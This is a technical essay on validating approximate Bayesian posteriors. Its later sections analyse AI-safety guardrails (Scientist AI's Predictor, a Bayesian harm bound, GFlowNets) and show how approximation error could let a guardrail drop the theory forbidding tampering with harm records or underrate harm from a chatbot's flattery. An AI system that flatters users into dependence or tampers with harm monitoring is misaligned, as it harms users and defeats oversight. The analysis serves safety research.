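Schad and Modrák (2024), in *How accurate are Bayes factor-based null hypothesis tests?*, added calibration plots and tested bridge sampling on three common experimental designs. In 20% of the simulations for the first design, 3% for the second and 37% for the third, the software warned that its estimate of the evidence might be unusually variable. When there was no warning, the Bayes factors were largely accurate. In the third design, the result for one effect was unclear after 200 simulations, but 1,000 simulations showed no bias.

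When there was a warning, the reported probabilities no longer matched how often the hypotheses were true. The average probability of an effect was too high when the prior was 20% and too low when it was 80%. Schad and Modrák conclude that the estimates were extremely noisy, not consistently biased in one direction. Very noisy estimates give probabilities near 0 or 1 more or less at random, and these average about 50%. Even comparing the average probability with the prior can therefore reveal noise when the prior is far from 50%.

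The usual diagnostics for the Markov chains found almost nothing wrong in these simulations, so draws that look good enough for estimating parameters can still give poor odds between hypotheses. The warnings tended to occur on data sets where some of the estimated variances were close to zero, which gives the posterior an awkward shape. Running the chains four times as long reduced the share of warnings only from 37% to 32.5%, which could be chance. Reparameterising the model seemed more promising and removed the warnings for some of the data sets.

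Analysing the simulations with and without warnings separately is valid because the warning depends only on the data, not on which hypothesis generated them. Discarding simulations in other ways can create a false alarm. Modrák reports spending a long time on an apparent calibration error that came from discarding data sets separately under each hypothesis, which changes how often each hypothesis is true among the remaining data sets.

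Schad and Modrák also found that fewer than 100 simulations were enough to reveal the bias in the runs with warnings, but that it took many more to build up evidence that the other runs were accurate. Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner tested the bridge-sampling software and a second package, which computes Bayes factors by direct numerical integration. Both passed all the available checks for every model they tested.

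## What simulation-based calibration misses, and the checks that complement it

SBC measures a method's average performance on simulated data, so a method can pass and still give a bad posterior for the learner's one real data set. Other checks use the real data directly, measure the approximation gap in nats, or express the error as a change of prior. Each can miss errors that another would find.

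### Errors that are rare or cancel out

Suppose a method is exact for 95% of the simulated data sets and gives half the correct standard deviation for the other 5%. Its 95% intervals then contain the true parameter 93.6% of the time. With 500 simulations, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, so the shortfall from 95% could be due to chance. But if the real data set resembles the 5%, intervals for data sets like it contain the true parameter only 67% of the time.

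Opposite errors can also cancel. In *Yes, but Did It Work?*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) fitted a mean-field q to a leukaemia data set with 7,129 features and only 72 cases. For one coefficient, q was mostly a spike at zero, far below the exact posterior. Yet a version of SBC that tests only for bias detected none, because the coefficient's prior is symmetric about zero and underestimates of positive values balance overestimates of negative ones.

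Ranking extra quantities, as Modrák and colleagues recommend, can expose cancelling errors, but the user has to think of the right quantity. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, instead concentrate the simulations around the real data:

1. Fit the model to the real data and draw θ′ from the approximate posterior.
2. Simulate a new data set from θ′.
3. Fit the model to the real and simulated data together.
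4. Rank θ′ among the draws from this second posterior.
5. Repeat with a new θ′ and plot the ranks.

The posterior after one data set is the prior for the next, so the ranks are still uniform when the method is exact.

Säilynoja and colleagues tried this on a model with 50 groups and five measurements per group, written in the same centred and non-centred forms as the eight-schools model. MCMC passed SBC in both forms with 500 simulations from the prior. They also ran posterior SBC on two data sets. In the first, the groups differed widely and the measurements were precise, and the centred form was well calibrated but the non-centred form was not. In the second, the groups were nearly identical and the measurements noisy, and the centred form often overestimated the spread between groups. The sampler's usual warnings also appeared in these cases, but they don't show the direction or size of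 the error.

A method can also pass posterior SBC even though it fails on average over the prior. For a predator–prey model of hares and lynxes, ordinary SBC indicated a problem, because the broad prior often produced unrealistic populations that were hard to fit. Posterior SBC on the historical pelt records found no problem. It was also faster, taking 2.5 hours for 500 simulations, while ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours for 250.

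With amortized inference, posterior SBC takes only seconds, but the network must handle data sets twice the size of the real one. Säilynoja and colleagues trained networks for two models of human decision-making, and both passed ordinary SBC. On two real data sets, posterior SBC showed at most minor problems for one model but severe miscalibration for the other, in its estimates of the average time a person needs to take in an image.

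Säilynoja and colleagues describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. They think it very unlikely that a biased method would stay consistent as data are added, but two errors from earlier sections can pass. If both fits keep the same explanation and drop its rival, θ′ always comes from the explanation that q kept. The result matches exact inference under a prior that ruled out the rival, so the ranks are uniform. If hypothesis A's gap exceeds B's by 3 nats both before and after the new data, the learner behaves as if A's prior odds were 20 times lower, and it also passes. If the difference grows from 3 to 6 nats as the data double, the learner's average belief in A falls, and the test can detect the error. Ordinary SBC can detect all these errors because it draws the true parameters and hypothesis from the original prior, not from the method under test.

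### Errors in the model

Because SBC simulates its data from the model, it cannot reveal that the model is wrong. Suppose the ten flips of the coin were seven heads in a row and then three tails. A program that treats the flips as independent can pass SBC perfectly and still be wrong about this coin. If the flips are independent, all 120 orders of seven heads and three tails are equally likely, whatever the coin's bias. Only two of those orders switch between heads and tails just once, so the probability of so few switches is 1.7%.

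*Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)* (Sennhenn-Reulen, 2025) recommends combining SBC with a holdout predictive check, in which the user fits the model to part of the real data and compares its predictions with the rest. The older posterior predictive check uses the same data to fit and test the model, which makes it less likely to reveal a bad model.

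A predictive check can fail because the model is wrong or because the approximation is poor. Passing is only weak evidence that either is sound, since a learner can forecast well with badly wrong parameters. When the model is wrong, the real data may also look unlike any of the simulated data used to train an amortized inference network, and Säilynoja and colleagues note that the network's accuracy is not guaranteed on such data.

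### Importance weights

Both forms of SBC usually require hundreds of fits. If one fit takes an hour, 400 fits take more than two weeks on a single machine. The diagnostic that Yao and colleagues propose needs only one fit, to the real data.

The program starts with the same ratios as importance sampling, the prior times the likelihood divided by q. If q is exact, every ratio equals the evidence. If q is too narrow, a few draws in its tails have very large ratios. The program fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest ratios (the top 300 for 10,000 draws). The curve's shape parameter, k, is the diagnostic, and it is larger when extreme ratios are more common. The variance of the ratios is infinite when k is above 0.5.

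Yao and colleagues consider q good when k is below 0.5, usable when k is between 0.5 and 0.7, and unreliable when k is above 0.7. The 0.7 threshold comes from *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), which also uses the fitted curve to smooth the largest ratios. The learner can then weight each draw from q by its smoothed ratio, which corrects much of the error if k is small.

When q and the exact posterior are both bell curves with the same centre, k has a simple formula for a q that is too narrow:

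k = 1 − (variance of q) / (exact variance)

With several unknowns, k depends only on the direction in which q is narrowest relative to the exact posterior. In the mean-field example with a correlation of 0.9, that direction is the posterior's long axis, where q has a tenth of the exact variance, so k is 0.9. With one unknown, k reaches 0.7 when q has 55% of the correct standard deviation, and q's 95% intervals then contain the truth only 72% of the time. A k just under 0.7 therefore supports using the reweighted draws but not q's own intervals. A q that is too wide gives a k of zero or less, so the diagnostic does not detect underconfidence.

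Yao and colleagues found that k was good for detecting fits that had stopped too early. For a linear regression with 100 coefficients, k was 0.61 under a strict stopping rule and 4.4 under the software's default. (Estimates of k from a finite number of draws can exceed 1, although the true value cannot.) For a mean-field q on the eight-schools model, k was 1.00 in the centred form and 0.64 in the non-centred form. On the leukaemia data, k was 9.8.

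The diagnostic is a poor measure of bias in the odds between hypotheses. Suppose that hypothesis A has 20 parameters and B has one, all independent in the posterior, and that q gives each of them 60% of the correct standard deviation. In theory k is 0.64 for both, though an estimate would probably be higher for A. The lower bound falls below the log evidence by 0.19 nats for B and 3.8 for A, so using it to compare them multiplies the odds against A by about 38. When k is small, the average of the ratios is a better estimate of the evidence than the lower bound, because it removes most of this bias.

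Yao and colleagues also show that k can fail to reveal when q has missed an explanation. In their example, the exact posterior has two well-separated peaks of the same width, holding 80% and 20% of the probability. If q matches the smaller peak, every ratio in practice equals 0.2 times the evidence. Since the evidence is unknown, this constant can't be distinguished from the correct one. The estimated k is zero, and the log evidence estimate is 1.6 nats too low. Starting the optimiser from several scattered points may reveal the other peak. In some models, as in the leukaemia case, a missing peak distorts q enough to raise k.

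An estimate can be good even when k is high, because a poor approximation q can still have the right centre. *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024), which estimates distances to exploding stars, found k ineffective for judging its approximations, at least for single best estimates of distance.

A classifier can supply the constant that importance weights lack. The program simulates many pairs of parameters and data from the prior and the model, and pairs each data set with a draw from q as well. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the true parameters from q's draws. The best possible classifier gives the true parameters a probability of

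p(θ | D) / ( p(θ | D) + q(θ | D) )

which is one half everywhere if q is exact. The user can evaluate this at the real data, which makes it a local test. In the example with two peaks, the output on the smaller peak would be 0.17 instead of 0.5, so the missing explanation would be visible even from q's own draws. If q has half the correct width, the output is one third at the centre and above 0.99 two standard deviations away. However, a real classifier is only as good as its training near the real data, where simulations may be scarce. It also needs draws from q for every simulated data set, so it is practical mainly with amortized inference.

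### Bracketing the evidence on simulated data

Bidirectional Monte Carlo, a method from Grosse and colleagues, can measure the gap itself. It runs annealed importance sampling in both directions to bound the log evidence of simulated data from above and below.

The forward run starts with a draw from the prior and gradually introduces the likelihood by raising it to a power β that increases from 0 to 1. At each step, the program multiplies a weight by the likelihood raised to the increase in β, then moves the draw with MCMC. The final weight equals the evidence on average, so its logarithm underestimates the log evidence on average. The chance that this logarithm exceeds the true log evidence by more than b nats is below exp(−b). The reverse run starts with the parameters that generated the data and lowers β from 1 to 0. Its final weight equals one over the evidence on average, so the negative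 of its logarithm overestimates the log evidence on average.

For the coin of unknown bias with seven heads, the log evidence is −7.19. With a single step, the forward estimate averages −10.00 and the reverse estimate −6.55, a difference of 3.45 nats. If the MCMC moves are ideal, dividing the path into K equal steps makes the average difference exactly 3.45/K, so a hundred steps reduce it to 0.035 nats. That is small enough to measure the 0.18-nat gap for the q that is right after three heads and one tail.

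Grosse and colleagues treat the log evidence as known once the two estimates agree to within about 1 nat. This is accurate enough to rank estimators that are off by tens of nats, but a 1-nat error still matters for the odds between two hypotheses. They also warn against relying on agreement between forward methods, because very different algorithms can give nearly the same value and all be far from the truth.

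To look for unequal approximation error, a user can simulate data from each hypothesis, compute upper and lower bounds on the log evidence, and measure how far the learner's own lower bound falls below them. If the gap is typically 4 nats for A and 1 for B, the learner probably underestimates A's log evidence by about 3 nats more than B's. This comparison is imperfect because each gap is measured on different data. Simulating data from A provides an exact posterior draw for A but not for B, so the method gives no upper bound on B's evidence for that data. B's gap could be larger on A's data than on B's, as it often is for a network trained only on simulations from B.

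Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, extend the method to the quality of posterior draws. Let q now be the distribution of draws at the end of the forward run. The average forward estimate is at most the log evidence minus KL(q ‖ p), and the average reverse estimate is at least the log evidence plus KL(p ‖ q). Therefore

average reverse estimate − average forward estimate ≥ KL(q ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ q)

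The second divergence is large when q misses an explanation, so the method can detect an explanation that the sampler never finds. But the method has only one exact draw per simulated data set. If the missing explanation holds 20% of the posterior probability, about one in five reverse runs starts there, and ten data sets give an 89% chance of at least one such run.

The bounds are rigorous only for simulated data. For a real data set, Grosse and colleagues estimate the model's top-level settings from the data, simulate new data with those settings, and measure the error on the simulated data. They then check that the algorithm behaves similarly on the real and simulated data. The method applies directly to annealed importance sampling and a few related algorithms, but not to an ordinary Markov chain.

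### The prior that an approximation implies

Rendsburg, Kristiadi and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Inductive Bias with Gibbs Priors*, express the error as a change in the learner's prior. They treat q as an exact posterior, keep the likelihood and solve Bayes' rule for the prior:

implied prior(θ) ∝ q(θ | D) / p(D | θ)

If q is exact, this gives back the original prior. Otherwise, the implied prior usually depends on the data. In the earlier example of a single measurement, the prior and the noise both have variance 1, so after a reading of y the exact posterior has mean y/2 and variance 0.5. If q has the right mean but a variance of 0.25, the implied prior has mean y/3 and variance 1/3. It is centred on 0 for a reading of 0 and on 1 for a reading of 3, so it can't be a prior chosen before the measurement. If q had a variance of 1 or more, the formula would not give a proper distribution.

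To find a compromise between these conflicting priors, Rendsburg and colleagues run a chain much like the one that Geweke used to check MCMC programs:

1. Start with any value of θ.
2. Simulate data from θ.
3. Fit q to those data and draw a new θ from it.
4. Return to step 2 and repeat many times.

The long-run distribution of θ is the Gibbs prior. In the measurement example, the new θ is half the old one, plus half the instrument's noise, plus a random draw with q's variance. In the long run the variance V of θ must therefore satisfy

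V = V/4 + 1/4 + (variance of q)

This gives V = 1, the original prior, with the exact posterior and V = 0.67 with q's variance of 0.25. The narrow q thus makes the learner act somewhat as if it had started with a more confident prior, but the match is imperfect. After a reading of 3, exact inference with the Gibbs prior gives a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.4, whereas q has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Rendsburg and colleagues therefore describe the Gibbs prior as a summary of the approximation's bias.

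Their Gaussian example has two unknowns and a mean-field q. The exact posterior is correlated because either the prior or the measurement noise is correlated. They calculate the Gibbs prior for both directions of the KL divergence. In the table, entropy measures overall spread, and covariance measures the link between the unknowns.

| Source of the correlation | Property of the prior | Original prior | Gibbs prior, KL(q ‖ p) | Gibbs prior, KL(p ‖ q) |
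|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Entropy (nats) | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.82 |
| Prior | Covariance | 1.45 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Noise | Entropy (nats) | 2.84 | 2.52 | 3.15 |
| Noise | Covariance | 0 | −0.52 | −1.13 |

When the prior is correlated, the Gibbs prior is less correlated. Correlated noise instead gives the Gibbs prior the opposite correlation, which partly cancels the noise's correlation and leaves the unknowns closer to independent in the posterior. The same approximation can therefore imply quite different preferences, depending on whether the correlation comes from the prior or the noise.

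The Gibbs prior is narrower than the original prior under KL(q ‖ p) and wider under KL(p ‖ q), matching the direction of the errors in q. But checking only its overall spread can miss most of the overconfidence. When the prior is correlated, KL(q ‖ p) lowers the posterior's entropy by 0.48 nats, from 1.50 to 1.02, but lowers the Gibbs prior's entropy by only 0.03 nats.

The Gibbs prior also works for whole hypotheses. In the earlier SBC example with two hypotheses and two possible results, one learner's log odds for A were always 3 nats too low. The chain then visits A 4.7% of the time, although the original prior was 50%. An exact learner with a 4.7% prior on A would hold the same beliefs as this learner, so here the Gibbs prior fully describes the error. But a learner that shifts its log odds 3 nats toward whichever hypothesis is more probable has a Gibbs prior of 50%, the same as an exact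 learner with the original prior.

Rendsburg and colleagues prove that different approximations can share a Gibbs prior. Their example has two hypotheses and three possible results. One learner gives the first hypothesis 20%, 40% or 50%, depending on the result, and another gives it 10%, 30% or 60%. Both have a Gibbs prior of about 41% for that hypothesis. So q can be wrong even when its Gibbs prior matches the original prior, although a mismatch does show that q is wrong.

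Rendsburg and colleagues also tested approximations for harder models. For a sum of ten random quantities, the Gibbs prior showed that an approximation overestimated the parameter μ. For a financial model with 100 hidden values, a long MCMC run almost reproduced the original prior. A mean-field q favoured less extreme values, and a q with correlations did so to a lesser degree. SBC detected the same faults, though it showed the error in μ only slightly. Rendsburg and colleagues found the Gibbs prior more informative, but they matched the two methods by the number of posterior draws. The chain that produced the Gibbs prior used 10,000 fits and SBC only 323, so the comparison favoured the chain wherever fitting took most of the computation.

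The chain also slows down with larger data sets, because each new θ stays closer to the old one. In the measurement example with exact inference, n measurements per data set require about 2n + 1 steps for each effectively independent draw, or 201 steps for 100 measurements. A chain may fail to converge because q is bad, the original prior is improper or the run was too short. Rendsburg and colleagues advise drawing no conclusion when this happens.

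### Which errors each check can detect

| Check | Data it uses | Overconfidence about parameters | Shift between hypotheses | Missing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBC | Simulated from the prior | Yes, on average | Yes, on average | Yes, if the prior produces it often enough |
| Posterior SBC | Simulated near the real data | Yes | Only if the shift changes as data are added | Not if both fits miss it |
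| Local classifier | Real data, after training on simulations | Yes | Yes, if the hypothesis is one of the unknowns | Yes, if the simulations include it |
| Importance weights | Real data | Yes, if severe | No | Not if q never visits it |
| Bidirectional Monte Carlo | Simulated from each hypothesis | Measures the total error, not its direction | Yes, as a typical difference in gaps | Yes, if the true parameters fall there |
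| Gibbs prior | Simulated by the chain | Sometimes | Yes, if the shift is consistent | Yes, if q always drops it |

Importance weights and posterior SBC are the checks most focused on the real data, but both start from draws of q. A user worried that q misses an explanation should therefore add a check that draws its true parameters from the prior. This check may need many simulations if the explanation is rare under the prior.

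### Repairing a miscalibrated posterior

The simulations used for SBC can also correct the posterior. In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) run the approximate method on many data sets simulated from the prior. For each data set, they subtract q's mean from the true parameter and divide by q's standard deviation to get a z-score. With an exact method, the z-scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the approximate method's z-scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, the learner widens its posterior for the real data by a factor of 2.5 around its mean. Another version searches for the scaling factor that gives a chosen interval, such as the 95% interval, the right coverage.

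When Cai and colleagues deliberately made a known posterior three times too narrow, the z-scores gave a correction factor of 3.08. They then fitted a variational q to the centred eight-schools model and corrected the posterior for μ, the average effect across schools, by a factor of 2.48, estimated from 1,000 simulated data sets. After the correction, the 95% intervals covered the true value 95.8% of the time, and the 50% intervals covered it 50.5% of the time.

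The corrected posterior had good coverage but did not match the exact posterior. The widths of the variational and MCMC posteriors differed by a factor of only about 2, but the correction was larger because q's centre was also wrong, by an amount that varied between data sets. If q had half the correct width, a correction factor of 2.48 would imply a typical error in the centre of about 0.73 exact standard deviations. The corrected posterior would still have this error, and would be 24% wider than the exact one to compensate.

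The correction applies to one quantity at a time, so it doesn't restore a missing correlation between two parameters. It uses the same factor for every data set, even if q is accurate for some and much too narrow for others. It also assumes that the model is right. If q has a single peak and misses a second explanation, widening that peak cannot restore the missing explanation or the correct probabilities of the two.

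Widening the posterior within each hypothesis also doesn't correct the odds between hypotheses, though a similar method could do so in simple cases. If a learner's average belief in A over simulated data sets is 14% when the prior is 50%, one can look for a constant to add to the log odds that brings the average back to 50%. In the two-hypothesis example, that constant is 3 nats, and adding it corrects the learner's beliefs completely. If the difference between the gaps varies between data sets, a constant corrects only its average effect.

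Drawing the true parameters from the posterior instead of the prior concentrates the correction on the real data, but Cai and colleagues show that this can damage even an exact posterior. With a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 1 and a reading of 1, the exact posterior has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71. New data simulated from it are centred on 0.5, and a fit to the new data alone pulls the estimate halfway to zero again, to 0.25 on average. The method treats this second pull as bias and wrongly changes the posterior mean to 0.75 and the standard deviation to 0.61.

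Posterior SBC avoids this mistake by fitting the real and simulated data together. But it tests the posterior for the combined data, so its result can't be used directly to correct the posterior for the real data alone. Cai and colleagues expect posterior recalibration to work better in models with many groups. If the data determine the overall distribution of the groups precisely, drawing a new group from the posterior is almost the same as drawing one from a known prior.

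## Consequences for what AI systems believe about the world

The earlier examples had an explicit prior and model, so there was an exact posterior to compare the approximation with. Large neural networks rarely have an explicit prior or model. Unequal approximation error can distort what such a system believes only if the system approximates a posterior.

Some researchers want to train a network to output posterior probabilities, which would give it an explicit posterior to approximate. A latent world model, which an agent uses to predict the results of its actions, often infers hidden states by maximising a lower bound on the log-likelihood of its observations. It then has an approximate posterior over the state of its surroundings, but usually not over its own weights, for which it has a single setting. A language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a text, without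 being given a list of hypotheses. Any posterior it has shows only in how its predictions change as the prompt gets longer.

### The Scientist AI Predictor

LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio co-leads, is developing Scientist AI, a system that would make predictions without pursuing goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety argument for Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor.

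The Predictor's training data distinguish what somebody said from what is true. If a web page calls a drug safe, the data record that the page made this claim, along with its source and date. Whether the drug is safe is a separate, unobserved statement with its own probability. Given a query, the Predictor Q outputs a probability that should match P_n, the exact posterior after conditioning a broad prior on the n records. A second network, the Explainer, can propose sets of unobserved statements relevant to the query. Q assigns probabilities to these statements, and the system averages over several sets. "Honest" here means faithful to P_n, which can itself be wrong if the data are poor.

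Training never rewards Q for the effects of its answers on the world. When the system is in use, a guardrail compares the log odds of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the log odds if it stays silent. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log odds by at least a threshold amount.

Bengio and colleagues prove that confident falsehoods become vanishingly rare as training continues, assuming that Q converges to P_n on nearly all the queries the system will receive. At a tolerance of 5%, a confident falsehood is a query for which Q gives less than 2.5% and P_n gives more than 5%, or Q gives more than 97.5% and P_n gives less than 95%. Each one involves an error of more than 2.5 percentage points, so convergence eventually makes such queries rare. The result therefore follows almost directly from the assumption, and it gives no rate for a finite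 amount of computation.

Their safety theorem concerns Predictors that are still imperfect. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log odds of the harm, as judged by P_n, by more than a set limit. The bound is

probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The derivation of the inequality sorts Predictors into narrow bands by training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. The inequality follows by averaging over the bands, so the substantive steps are the arguments that R and C are small.

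Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of Predictors made each error, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. C should be small because training receives no signal about which Predictors would cause harm.

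The safety argument does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by limited data or computation. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also lists one-off honest mistakes as outside the argument's scope.

### Correlated underestimates of harm without a goal

Honest mistakes can be correlated if they have a common cause. Suppose P_n assigns 10% probability to the explanation that constant flattery slowly makes vulnerable users dependent on the chatbot. Thousands of replies are risky if this explanation is true and harmless if it is false. If the explanation's approximation gap is 5 nats larger than its rival's, then by the weight formula its odds fall from 1 to 9 to about 1 to 1,336, a probability of 0.075%. Every estimate of harm that depends on the explanation falls by a factor of about 130.

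All 10,000 misjudgments then follow from one error, so if 1% of Predictors make that error, the same 1% make all 10,000 misjudgments. This can happen without any Predictor having a goal. In the time-series examples, simple approximations also did worst with explanations in which a slow effect builds up through many linked hidden states.

The theorem still applies to this case, because it defines danger by its effects. Bengio and colleagues state that their argument about loss bands covers ordinary approximation error as well as hidden goals. But the bound may no longer be small. Suppose that one in a million untrained Predictors in some band underweights the explanation badly enough to be dangerous. If the explanation is hard for every network of that design, half of the trained Predictors in the band might underweight it that badly. C would then be at least 500,000, and the bound at least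 one half. Withholding information about consequences would not prevent this, since training can miss an explanation because it is hard to compute. In a technical remark, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if harmful errors lie along directions in which Predictors can vary widely with little change in loss.

They reply to the worry about intractable posteriors in two places. On safety, they argue that limited approximation may require caution but doesn't reward the system for steering the world. Errors should appear as higher loss or greater uncertainty, and the system can respond by widening its safety margins or declining to answer. On accuracy, they say their guarantees hold only in the limit of enough data and computation. Until then, averaging over the Explainer's proposals reduces the error, and the safety margin should grow with whatever error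 remains.

The reply answers the concern that approximation might create a hidden goal. It is less convincing about shared errors, because a margin only helps if it is at least as large as the error on the queries that matter. If Q is within 2 percentage points of P_n on 99.9% of queries, a 2-point margin covers the error on those queries. But the error in the flattery example is nearly 10 points, and all the affected queries could be among the remaining 0.1%. An approximation also isn't always more uncertain where it is less accurate, as the overconfident methods in earlier sections showed.

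Averaging may not help either if the Explainer rarely proposes the neglected explanation. If each proposal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it, a thousand proposals would all miss it about 90% of the time. In the earlier essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio calls missing explanations the really serious danger for this kind of system. Spurious explanations mostly make the system too cautious, and slightly wrong probabilities can be tuned, but a missing explanation can make it confidently wrong about harm, and sampling from the network doesn't reveal what is missing. Bengio suggests drawing hypotheses from a second, more exploratory model and making sure that the system considers every theory in the human literature. With the second measure, the system would miss only explanations that people have missed too.

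So far this is a conjecture about a design. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the Predictor and list efficient approximation of the posterior as future work. Measuring the effect would require a trained Predictor and a problem small enough to compute P_n exactly.

### The Bayesian harm bound

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that is more cautious than one based on the posterior average. It judges an action by the highest probability of harm under any theory that is still plausible. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, this probability is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

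The guarantee depends on the true theory keeping enough posterior weight. Let W be one divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. When a new observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies W by the ratio of z's probability averaged over all theories to its probability under the true theory. If z comes from the true theory, this ratio is at most 1 on average. W therefore doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

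The guardrail ranks theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the guardrail never drops the true theory, with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds even if the observations depend on one another.

Unequal approximation error can break the guarantee. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, so α has to be just under 0.0005. If the exact posterior probability of the true theory is still 1%, the guardrail should keep it. But if its approximation gap is 5 nats larger than the other theories' gaps, its approximate probability is 0.00007. This is below α, so the guardrail drops the true theory, and the maximum probability of harm under the remaining theories may be far below the true probability.

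If no two theories' gaps differ by more than Δ nats, the weight formula implies that each theory's approximate weight is at least exp(−Δ) times its exact probability. Multiplying α by exp(−Δ) therefore restores the guarantee. For a difference of 5 nats, α would have to fall from 0.0005 to about 0.0000034. The guardrail would then keep many more theories, some of which are likely to predict harm from almost any action. The user would also need a reliable limit on Δ for theories whose exact evidence is unknown.

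Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a gambling task with ten levers, in which a reward above a threshold causes an explosion. The task began with 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so the guarantee gives a success rate of at least 90% when α is 0.0001 and no useful bound once α exceeds about 0.001. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was near zero, which led to few explosions but little reward. As α approached one, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. A computer can update 1,024 theories exactly, so the experiment shows how caution reduces reward but not how approximation affects the guardrails. Bengio and colleagues list correcting approximation error as an open problem and warn that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

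*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post, points out that the bound gives no guarantee if the true theory is missing from the list of hypotheses or has a prior of zero. An approximate learner that gives the true theory no weight also has no guarantee, even if its prior includes that theory.

### GFlowNets and the difficulty of checking the fit

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, can approximate a posterior over theories. It builds an object step by step, for example by adding one arrow at a time to a diagram of causes and effects. *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes* (2022) explains that a perfectly trained GFlowNet produces each object with a probability proportional to its reward. If only two diagrams are possible and their rewards are 3 and 1, the network should produce them 75% and 25% of the time. Setting the reward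 to the prior times the evidence makes these probabilities the posterior.

Even a perfectly trained network reproduces any error in its reward. If the reward uses a lower bound on the evidence for each diagram, the network will sample each diagram with a weight discounted by however far its bound falls below the true evidence.

Training also introduces errors. A GFlowNet learns by making the probability flowing into each partial object match the probability flowing out. If it never builds the diagrams in one region, it can meet this condition for everything it does build and still miss, for example, a fifth of the posterior. Its estimate of the total reward will then be too low, but this is hard to detect because the correct total is unknown. GFlowNets can also train on objects from other sources, which helps if those objects include some from the missing region.

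The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) includes Bayesian methods for Scientist AI in its research agenda. It sees sampling in proportion to reward as a way to keep a learner from settling on a single explanation. But AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* says that nobody knows how to efficiently evaluate how well a GFlowNet fits the ideal distribution, because that distribution is hard to sample from.

*Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) tested GFlowNets on biological problems small enough to list every possible object. It concludes that many GFlowNets in practice may produce low-reward objects too often without their users knowing. Its test compares the distribution of rewards. It would therefore miss a network that produces only one of two explanations with equal rewards, because the rewards would still look exactly right.

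Simulation-based calibration could in principle expose a missing explanation, but it would take a great deal of computation for Scientist AI. The Predictor trains on one enormous data set, so a full test would require simulating hundreds of data sets of that size and training a new Predictor on each. Tests on small artificial worlds are feasible, but they would show only how the method behaves on those worlds.

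### Whether inference is the hard part

Some alignment researchers object that work on better posteriors contributes little to safety, because even reliable inference would leave the main problem unsolved. People may not know whether a theory implies harm even if it predicts the world well, especially if they can't interpret the terms it is written in. Getting an AI system to report what it knows in such cases is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

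An example in the harm-bound paper supports the objection. Under one theory, the harm signal appears when harm has occurred, and under another, it appears when the system records harm. While the recording works, both theories predict the same observations, so exact inference cannot separate them and their posterior odds stay at the prior odds. A cautious guardrail can keep both theories and avoid actions that are harmful under either one, including tampering with the recording.

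Unequal approximation error can defeat a guardrail that relies on keeping several interpretations. If the approximation gap is 5 nats smaller for the theory about recorded harm than for the theory that forbids tampering, the odds of the first theory relative to the second rise by a factor of 148 without a single observation in its favour. The guardrail may then discard the theory that forbids tampering. Better inference can reduce this risk, but good inference is not enough on its own.

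Bengio and colleagues say that their 2026 design only partly solves the problem of latent knowledge. It requires the Explainer to state its reasons in ordinary language, and an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should raise the training loss. They concede that a network could still hold beliefs it cannot express this way. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie, so people could trust it when it is highly confident. A Predictor that underweights an explanation of harm would be a counterexample, because it would report its belief sincerely and still be confidently wrong relative to P_n.

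Critics also doubt that an elaborate posterior would do better than an ensemble of networks that start from different random weights. If each network is roughly one draw from the posterior, ten networks give a rough picture of it. But about 60% of the time, ten draws will miss a theory that has a 5% probability, so a full posterior is mostly useful for capturing improbable theories. The critics reply that a guardrail that responds to every improbable theory would block nearly everything.

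### World models with hidden states

Agents that learn to control robots or play games often use latent world models. One network infers a hidden state at each moment, another predicts the next state, and both train by maximising a lower bound. The inference network typically uses only past and present observations, because an agent must act before it sees the future. The exact posterior over a past state also uses later observations, so this restriction creates a gap between the network's approximation and the exact posterior.

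Suppose an agent sees a closed box and later gets a brief look inside. According to hypothesis A, the box has contained either a ball or nothing from the start, with equal probability. According to hypothesis B, the contents are settled only when the box opens. Under both hypotheses, the agent identifies the contents correctly 90% of the time. The probability of seeing a ball is 50% under both, so the observation doesn't favour either.

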